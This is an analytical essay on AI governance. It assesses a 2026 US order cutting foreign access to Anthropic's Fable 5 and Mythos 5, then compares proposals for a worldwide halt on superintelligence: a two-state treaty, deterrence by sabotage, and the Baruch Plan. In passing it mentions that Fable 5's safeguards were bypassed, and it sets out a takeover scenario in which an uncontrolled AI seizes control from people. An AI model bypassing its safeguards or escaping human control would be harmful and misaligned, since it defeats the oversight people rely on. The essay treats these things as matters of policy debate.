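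Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* that Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only that month. Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying too much on American providers. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the ban a "massive wake-up call", though his company would gain if customers acted on that view.

The clearest loss to security was at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the institute was evaluating the two models when it lost access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, mainly lost the prospect of using Mythos. Agence Europe reported before the order that Anthropic had offered ENISA the model but that they had not yet agreed on terms. Some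 early users of Mythos Preview kept access throughout, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos.

Losing the model for eighteen days probably did limited damage, because it had been public for only three days. The same order could do far more harm once hospitals and power companies have spent years building their defences around a particular model.

Many Europeans took the order as an attack on Europe. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, describes it as a "kill switch" and an extension of American efforts to contain China. Christakis thinks this misreads what happened. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone. They then found no clear legal power to forbid Americans from using an American product, so they turned to export controls, which apply only to foreigners. In the 1990s the United States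 had similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it. For two weeks, the models were unavailable in the United States as well as abroad.

This convincingly explains the letter of 12 June, but it does not explain the letter of 26 June. By then officials were choosing which organisations to exempt, and although export law allowed them to choose foreign ones, they approved American ones. A French engineer at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5 again, while one at a French power company could not.

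### Trusted partners

The order came three days before the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, met at Evian-les-Bains in France. Andrea Renda, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. According to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, the partners could be countries or companies, and some delegates raised the idea with Lutnick at the opening dinner.

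Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave the best argument for European access. American and European financial systems are interconnected, she said, so both sides benefit if Europeans can safely use the best models (The National (2026)). An attacker who breaks into a bank in Frankfurt may be able to reach one in New York. President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

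Two weeks later, the ban and its licence requirement were gone, but foreign organisations were still waiting for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the American government on extending access to its international partners. The company had just promised, under threat of renewed controls, to cooperate on future releases, so it had good reason to ask the government before giving the model to anyone abroad.

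A trusted-partner scheme would help its member countries. India is not in the G7, but its banks and hospitals run much of the same software as Europe's and face the same attackers. If membership depends more on being an American ally than on security needs, the scheme will divide countries much as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

### Reasons, notice and appeal

Secrecy cannot fully excuse Lutnick for giving no reasons in his first letter. He could have written that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and that the ban would end when Anthropic fixed them. This would not have helped attackers, and sources gave the press much more detail within two days. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked him for the evidence behind the order and the criteria for ending it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked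 whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security. White House officials say they had first spent hours asking the company to cooperate. Even by the officials' account, customers had no notice, and Christakis faults the administration for not at least warning its allies.

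Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the requirement. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that officials did not have to ask them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the letter rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he did not publish the assessment.

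At that hearing, a congresswoman from Washington state could press Kessler about an order that had cut off her constituents, but the British hospitals that had lost the same model had no representative there. Their government could raise the matter over dinner at a summit, while a hospital in Kenya could not expect its government to have that chance.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Christakis observes that the order excluded a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American cybercriminal. A former American official quoted in the New York Times called it "absurd" that the United States would sell advanced chips to China while barring Canadians from a model. Rozenshtein writes that banning Anthropic's foreign staff might have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

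Restricting access by nationality had some merit, since American police can arrest an American who misuses a model, and most people who spy for other countries are foreign nationals. But a competent intelligence service can use a stolen American account, and the order treated Canada the same as China. Checking who users are and what work they do would have been a better filter, though it would have taken longer than an evening.

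### The company's own list

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April, two months before the government did. A company choosing its customers is more like a shopkeeper who won't sell someone a knife than a state that forbids the sale. Anthropic did not stop anyone else from building a similar model, and it gave a public reason for its decision. It also took nothing away from anyone, because outsiders had never had the model.

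Anthropic did little better than Lutnick on appeal and accountability. An agency that wanted Mythos could only ask for access. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says that ENISA spent weeks petitioning for a place on the list, and describes the EU as queuing to see threats to its own infrastructure. IAPP reports that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA about the model's risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The American government had opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while its National Security Agency kept using it. Foreign applicants probably had less influence on the list than Washington did.

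Nationality was not a formal bar, since Canada's government was given access. But Anthropic, a private company with commercial interests, was deciding which countries' networks to protect first. The French council argues that companies which call a technology too dangerous to spread can use the danger to justify keeping control of the technology and its revenue. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping Mythos off the market, so its claim of danger was probably not just a sales pitch.

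Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic therefore objected to how the government used such a power, not to the government having it. The same principle would require Anthropic to publish its criteria for Project Glasswing and have someone outside the company hear complaints from those it refused. An AI company is small compared with a state, but if its model finds security flaws in widely used software, its choice of customers affects the safety of people who have never dealt with it.

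### Whether restored access is enough

Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. By the same reasoning, British hospitals were no freer on 2 July, when they had Fable 5 again, than on 20 June, when they did not. They had the model because Lutnick had allowed it, and he had reserved the right to reverse his decision. They had been just as dependent on 10 June, when the model was new and nobody had mentioned a ban.

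Such a power can affect people's choices even when nobody uses it. Suppose European officials are considering a large fine on an American AI company. If they think Washington might respond by cutting off the model that guards Europe's power grids, they may settle for a small fine, even though nobody has threatened them. American developers already face similar pressure. An executive order of 2 June invites them, but does not require them, to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. However, Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they decline.

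Dependence alone is not enough for domination. If it were, nearly everyone would be unfree, since any supplier can stop supplying. A Belgian would be unfree just because he depends on a foreign company for his email. It also matters whether the dependent party can go elsewhere, and whether anything besides the stronger party's own wishes limits what it can do.

Europeans who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's, and much of Anthropic's defence was that these models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. Mythos 5 had no such substitute in June, since Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The complaint of domination is therefore much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, where it is fairly weak, though few foreigners had access to Mythos 5 before the order.

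The government did have reasons to relent. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. But this risk protects customers only while they are valuable. A ban on a small country that buys little would do the United States almost no harm, and that country could not invoke any rule against it.

Anthropic wanted to sell foreigners access to Fable 5, they wanted to buy it, and Lutnick threatened the company with prosecution if it went ahead. Defenders of the order can also say that the United States only withheld a benefit it had never owed. Declining to share one's own property does not interfere with anyone, but this access was Anthropic's to sell. The government has well-established authority over American companies, but using that authority can still harm their customers abroad.

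The French council proposes making Europe independent through its own computing power and frontier models. That would take years, and Christakis warns that giving up American models in the meantime would only weaken Europe's defenders. European independence would also do little for a country such as Ghana, which might end up depending on Paris instead of Washington.

A cheaper remedy is to limit the power by agreement. The United States could promise its partners to withdraw access only on published grounds, with notice where possible, and subject to review by a panel that includes them. American officials could still cut off a model, but they would have to justify the decision to people outside their own government. The list of 26 June had no such protection, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of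 Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A G7 scheme that let the United States change access at any time would leave members just as dependent on it as before.

### Speed and secrecy

Limits of this kind could be dangerous in a real emergency. If a jailbreak had turned Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon, consultation would have given attackers more time with it, and a detailed public explanation might have taught them how to use it. Warning a dozen allied governments would have made a leak more likely. If officials wait for a hearing and the danger proves real, they will struggle to justify the delay to the people who were harmed.

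This is a good argument for letting officials act first, and Bostrom's worry about fast-moving dangers supports it. The "is informed" letter is useful for this reason. The Axios report of 12 June also gives a sensible purpose for a short ban, to let the government strengthen its own systems before more people had the model. But European and Canadian systems needed strengthening too, and their defenders got no help from the models during that time.

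The need for speed lasts only days and does not excuse officials from explaining themselves afterwards. Within a week, they could have shown the evidence to a small group with security clearances, including judges and experts from close allies. Britain's AI Security Institute would have been an obvious choice, since it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Keeping the evidence from Anthropic made even less sense, because the company had to repair the flaw.

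An emergency order can also be written to expire unless officials renew it. Lutnick wrote that the ban would last "until further notice". With a fourteen-day limit, he would have had to defend it to someone by 26 June.

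## Proposals for a few states to enforce a worldwide limit on AI

Lutnick's order of June 2026 covered two models and lasted eighteen days. Some researchers want a limit on AI that would cover every country and might last for decades. They expect a few powerful states, chiefly the United States and China, to enforce it. The American government proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, when no other government had the bomb.

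### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American plan to a new UN commission. The plan's main ideas came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely shaped, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, beginning with the uranium supply, and nobody else could study atomic explosives. It would spread its plants around the world and license countries to run research reactors and make medical tracers. Inspection would be fairly simple, because any government running its own dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

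Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints the speech in which Baruch offered to give up America's atomic bombs. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew, but only once the control system was working and governments had agreed on punishments. Until then the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium and take over its plants while the United States stayed armed. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix the stages in advance, but he made the last one depend on the controls being "adequate", and the Americans would have had a large say in whether they were.

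Baruch also wanted to abolish the Security Council veto for atomic offences, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year. America would have lost its veto too, but most UN members then sided with Washington, so the Soviet Union was much more likely to be punished. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that his automatic punishments went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

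The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith, sent a telegram relaying Gromyko's call for a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy "existing stores" of them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Each government wanted the other to be the first to take a step that would be hard to reverse.

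The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a contemporary newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko again objected to the loss of the veto. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. OSTI, an American government science office, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

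The Baruch Plan's order of steps and its terms on the veto gave Stalin good reasons to refuse it, but he would probably have refused anyway. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cites Gromyko's later view that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The Soviet Union was already working on one, and tested it in 1949. Still, the United States had offered to eventually give up all its bombs, and none of the five nuclear-weapon states has since promised to do so by a fixed date.

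Writers on AI often return to this episode. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they tend to treat it as a warning, though a few want to revive the idea of an international body that controls the dangerous technology itself. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) traces such ideas to an older faith in rule by international experts, which led American lawyers to discuss a world air force in 1944. One of Baruch's difficulties would be smaller for AI, because nobody has yet built the superintelligent systems that the new proposals would forbid, so no government would have to disarm first.

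### A treaty run by two states

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They fear that companies will build it before anyone knows how to make it pursue human aims, and that it would then take control from people and probably kill them. Their treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers had solved that problem, which might take decades.

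Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits the amount of computation used to train it. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would be illegal. DeepSeek used about three times that for its V3 model. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and officials could exempt safe projects such as self-driving cars and medical systems. Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to a declared and monitored site.

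Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But each year, developers need only roughly a third as much computation as the year before to train an equally capable model. After four years at that pace, the same sixteen chips could train in nine days a model as capable as one that would now take them two years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods as well, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where some of them work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

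The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. The council would choose the head of the technical staff, approve surprise inspections and judge alleged violations. Other members could join some of its discussions by invitation, suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them, so the two countries could rewrite the treaty for everyone and even exempt themselves. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, any member can block a change to the main text.

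The United States and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead as a result. But the limits would restrict the two powers less than other countries. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so each could block one on its own territory, though their intelligence agencies would keep monitoring each other. Developers could also keep running models they had trained before the treaty began. The most powerful of these are American and Chinese, and a Brazilian company could never lawfully train a rival to them. It could use the models whose weights are public, but for models with private weights, the treaty's starting date would work much like the January 1967 cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

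The draft would enforce its limits even on states that refused to join. They could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need special authorisation to buy many ordinary advanced chips. They could still rent monitored chips abroad unless members decided to stop that too. If there were credible evidence that such a state was working towards superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission has that aim. A member could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it resumed the forbidden work.

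Scher and colleagues want the limit enforced worldwide because they estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They would allow an attack only if it was necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons, stop when the danger ended, and not try to seize territory or change the regime. None of the attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran took place under rules this specific. But the members of the council that would review each attack afterwards are the two states most likely to carry one out, and either could veto a finding against itself.

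### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the AI data company Scale AI. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They rely instead on rival states' fear of a superintelligence. If one state tries to build one, its rivals face either a state that could dominate them or a machine that nobody controls, so they will sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other.

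The sabotage would escalate. Spies would first learn what a rival was doing, then hackers or bribed employees would quietly spoil its training runs. If that failed, the attackers could openly disable cooling systems or power plants, and finally fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think large states already face this threat. No one can defend an above-ground data centre from modern missiles, and burying one would take years longer and cost far more.

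Any powerful state can decide for itself to act against a rival's AI project that it believes is too dangerous, without the agreement of a court or council. This may restrain the United States and China, because each can hurt the other. It does not protect Indonesia, which could not stop an American project it thought reckless or deter an attack on its own project.

The Cold War standoff also had a clearer trigger, since everyone would notice a nuclear attack. Governments may disagree in good faith about when an ordinary AI project has become a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals agree on the steps of escalation and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping to declared limits. These measures would make the AI standoff start to resemble the treaty they consider unrealistic, though backed by an open threat of force.

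They deny calling for attacks, and compare themselves to analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. The denial is only partly convincing, because they also advise governments to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on AI projects. But they recommend this so that nobody has to use missiles, and they would put data centres far from cities.

For weaker states and terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation. Governments would track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, add features that disable smuggled chips, and ban publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. The aim is to keep dangerous AI in the hands of "responsible" states and away from terrorists and "small pariah states." Few governments would object to keeping AI that can design viruses from terrorists. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain how a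 state could qualify as responsible, and the states with the chips would presumably decide which ones do.

| | Baruch Plan | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An international authority, with no veto over punishment | The United States and China, each with a veto | Each state able to sabotage a rival |
| Whom the limit binds | States that join | Every state, whether or not it joins | Any state whose project a capable rival fears |
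| Limits on the enforcers | The United States gives up its bombs, but last | The same training limits, but they keep their existing models | Fear of one another |
| What other states receive | Licensed reactors, tracers and some atomic power | Chips and AI services under inspection | A share of later gains, still to be negotiated |

### Stopping a danger to everyone

The two AI proposals rest on much the same moral argument. If anyone who builds a superintelligence might kill everybody, then states able to prevent it may do so without asking the builder or holding a vote. The same reasoning applies to a man mixing explosives in his kitchen in a block of flats. The other residents may stop him without his agreement, although they have no general authority over him. If only two residents are strong enough to hold him, it hardly matters that nobody elected them.

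The self-defence argument goes further than Nye's argument that neighbours may object to a new nuclear arsenal, because dangerous AI threatens everyone on earth. It also avoids much of the difficulty about the right to rule, since self-defence does not require one. But it justifies only what is needed to stop dangerous AI. It does not give the enforcing states the right to dictate economic terms to other countries or read everyone's private communications. And if the enforcing states are building dangerous AI themselves, restraining others does not make the world safe.

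In 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were American and Chinese, so the argument applies to the United States and China, the proposed enforcers, before it applies to Brazil or Kenya. Scher and colleagues accept this, since their treaty would stop both powers. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan, the two powers could keep improving their models up to a limit that nobody has defined, while denying chips to others.

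The self-defence argument also does not justify the treatment of non-members well. A state that refuses to sign but has no large data centres threatens nobody, so cutting off its supply of ordinary advanced chips looks more like pressure to join than self-defence. The drafters reply that unmonitored chips could end up in a secret project. But they suggest a milder remedy for Taiwan, whose disputed status makes membership awkward. Taiwan would accept inspections without joining, and they could offer the same terms to any country that dislikes the council.

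### How large the risk is

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower chance.

Whether a halt would save lives overall depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction and how many deaths it would otherwise prevent. As a rough calculation, suppose a twenty-year halt delayed medicines that would have saved 3 million lives a year, about a twentieth of all deaths. That would mean 60 million lives lost. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save as many lives, on average, as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should therefore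 accept the halt even if it removed only a tenth of the danger, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should refuse even if it removed all of it. If AI would otherwise prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to lower the risk by 7.5 points, and even someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent might hesitate.

These calculations leave out the loss of future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and the exemptions for medical AI, which would reduce the harm a halt would cause. People who agree that one may stop a man from mixing explosives can still reasonably disagree about whether developing AI is similarly dangerous.

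Hendrycks and colleagues cite a much stricter standard from the first atomic test. Some physicists had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, held that any risk above three in a million was too high. By that measure, even a risk of 0.1 per cent is more than 300 times too high. A sceptic can answer that delaying one test would not have cost millions of lives. Compton also chose the figure when Oppenheimer asked him, and nobody consulted the other people whose lives were at risk.

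Raz's requirement that subjects be able to recognise an authority is less of a problem here than it was for the June order. The arguments about superintelligence are mostly public, and a government in Nairobi can read them as easily as one in Washington, but people who have read them still disagree. That seems a good reason to require more confidence for harsher measures. Even a fairly doubtful government might accept a register of large chip clusters, but bombing a cluster should require much stronger evidence than a survey of opinion.

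### Mistakes and abuse

Inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computation a building can do, but they cannot tell from outside whether it is training a forbidden model, forecasting the weather or designing aircraft. An attacker who guesses wrong would kill people for nothing, as governments did when they misread the evidence about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Several possible targets, including Russia and Pakistan, also have nuclear weapons, so a strike on a data centre there could start the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

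A ban might also make things worse. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that prohibition may drive development underground or offshore, leaving it to the most reckless developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that anyone could police a worldwide limit without watching every use of AI. That objection is weaker against a limit on training than against a limit on use, because training for now takes thousands of expensive chips. It will become stronger if training becomes possible on ordinary computers.

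The treaty's two leading members could abuse the powers it would give them. They would receive everything the technical staff learned about other countries' data centres and declared training runs, could cap the world's production of AI chips, and would decide when to end the halt. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if the race continues, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made.

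This is a good reply to someone who wants no treaty, but it does not meet the objection of someone who wants a treaty in which more states make the decisions. The drafters favour a small council because it can change the rules quickly, but they also let the head of the technical staff tighten limits immediately for thirty days in an emergency. A larger council, with members from Africa, Latin America and South Asia, could use those thirty days to decide whether to keep the change. Requiring a vote of all members to renew the treaty every ten years would also give the two powers a reason to listen to the rest. The five nuclear-weapon states lost that reason when the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent in 1995.

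*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) cites Han, who classifies AI governance by whether its rules are binding and whether people make them democratically. Han considers the problems most pressing when rules bind people who had no democratic part in making them. A treaty that two governments can amend on behalf of nearly two hundred would be an extreme case, and one of those two is not accountable to voters in its own country.

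### The builders have not asked either

People who object that a halt lacks consent have to explain why the AI race is any better. *Cognitive Comparability* reports that prominent researchers consider it impermissible to build superintelligence without humanity's explicit agreement, because that imposes the risk on everyone. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made a similar complaint about AI in July 2026, saying that an experiment was under way on human societies "without a plan, and without consent" (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*).

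A farmer in Ghana has not agreed to let American companies risk her life with AI or to let America and China forbid it. Since others will decide for her either way, her lack of consent alone cannot settle the matter, and the two decisions have to be compared by how they would affect her. Governments can lift a halt that proves to be a mistake, but no one can reverse an extinction. That is a strong point in favour of the halt, though lifting it later would not help people who had already died of diseases that could have been cured.

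The demand for consent can also be too strict. Buchanan and Keohane's objection to a universal veto applies here too, since one government could forbid superintelligence forever, even after researchers had made it safe. A more workable rule would require the builders to show people in other countries that the danger has become small, through a body those people help choose.

A public statement on superintelligence from late 2025 calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and "strong public buy-in". It had about 68,000 signatures at first, according to *From Slaves to Synths?*, and more than 133,000 by the time of *Cognitive Comparability*. The signatories are a tiny share of humanity and have no right to speak for the rest. Scher and colleagues quote the statement but leave out public agreement when they suggest conditions for ending the halt.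 They mention scientific consensus, controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project.

### Paying states to go without

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews schemes that would give other countries a reason to accept limits. Governments could pool money and researchers in a joint laboratory, or leading states could share AI resources and technology with states that are behind. Some researchers also propose a penalty: certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The review also cites Claire Dennis and others, who suggest that benefit-sharing may appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. Benefit-sharing for that purpose would be much like the American AI Exports Program.

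Giving countries chips as a benefit spreads the means of building dangerous systems, much as Atoms for Peace spread nuclear skills. Giving them money or access to models on American computers avoids this, but the giver can stop either one.

A halt also makes benefit-sharing harder, because there are no profits from superintelligence to divide while nobody may build it. Compensation would have to come from the AI that companies already sell, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted offers members chips and infrastructure for permitted uses but no payments. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will later develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, with "negotiated benefit-sharing", after a period of growth and better relations. But they also compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. With a gap in power that large, weaker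 countries would have trouble collecting the share they were owed.

Excluded states would therefore do better with something they could hold from the start. In discussing mass unemployment within a country, Hendrycks and colleagues note that a government can withhold money it has promised. They suggest giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of the country's computing power that only that citizen could use or rent out. Countries could hold similar keys to chips that are spread over several neutral states and can run only approved models. The arrangement would need inspectors, and a host could still shut off the chips on its territory, but access would be harder to revoke than a subscription.

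### The Geneva dialogue and the middle powers

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia (United Nations, 2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). It produced a non-binding summary by the two chairs.

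In the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs report growing agreement that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. They add that countries need the capacity to use AI well, not just access to it. These priorities partly conflict with a worldwide cap, because many of the governments at Geneva wanted more computing power, while the treaty is meant to prevent anyone from having too much of it unsupervised. A cap would still leave room for some of what they want, since a hospital or a farm service needs far less than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to adapt a model. But a country that has just begun to build data centres would face the limit after the leaders had already trained their models.

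In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation are closing. A law centre in Delhi helped run a session straight afterwards, with many participants from Africa, Asia and Latin America (Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)). The Dialogue cannot set or block a limit, but it is useful to excluded states because American and Chinese officials would have to defend a limit there in front of the people it would bind.

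Other analysts advise governments to look for bargaining power. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), presents four scenarios based on how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of cheap alternatives.

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

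Excluded states would be weakest in Chokepoint World, where a few American companies would have systems that no one else could copy. The US government would have the power and a strong motive to keep those systems from foreigners. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the beginnings of this in the June order, which came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to fifteen partner countries. If the gap between the American companies and other developers were small, a country could turn to open models and would depend less on American goodwill. But a worldwide limit would be harder to enforce, because many more developers would be close to the frontier.

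Their main advice is to control something the leaders need, which they think would help in almost every scenario. It would also help in negotiating a treaty. The United States and China cannot monitor the world's chips without help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with such leverage may join the council. The Dutch government could ask for a seat in return for supervising ASML. Ghana and most of the 163 countries that went to Geneva have no such company.
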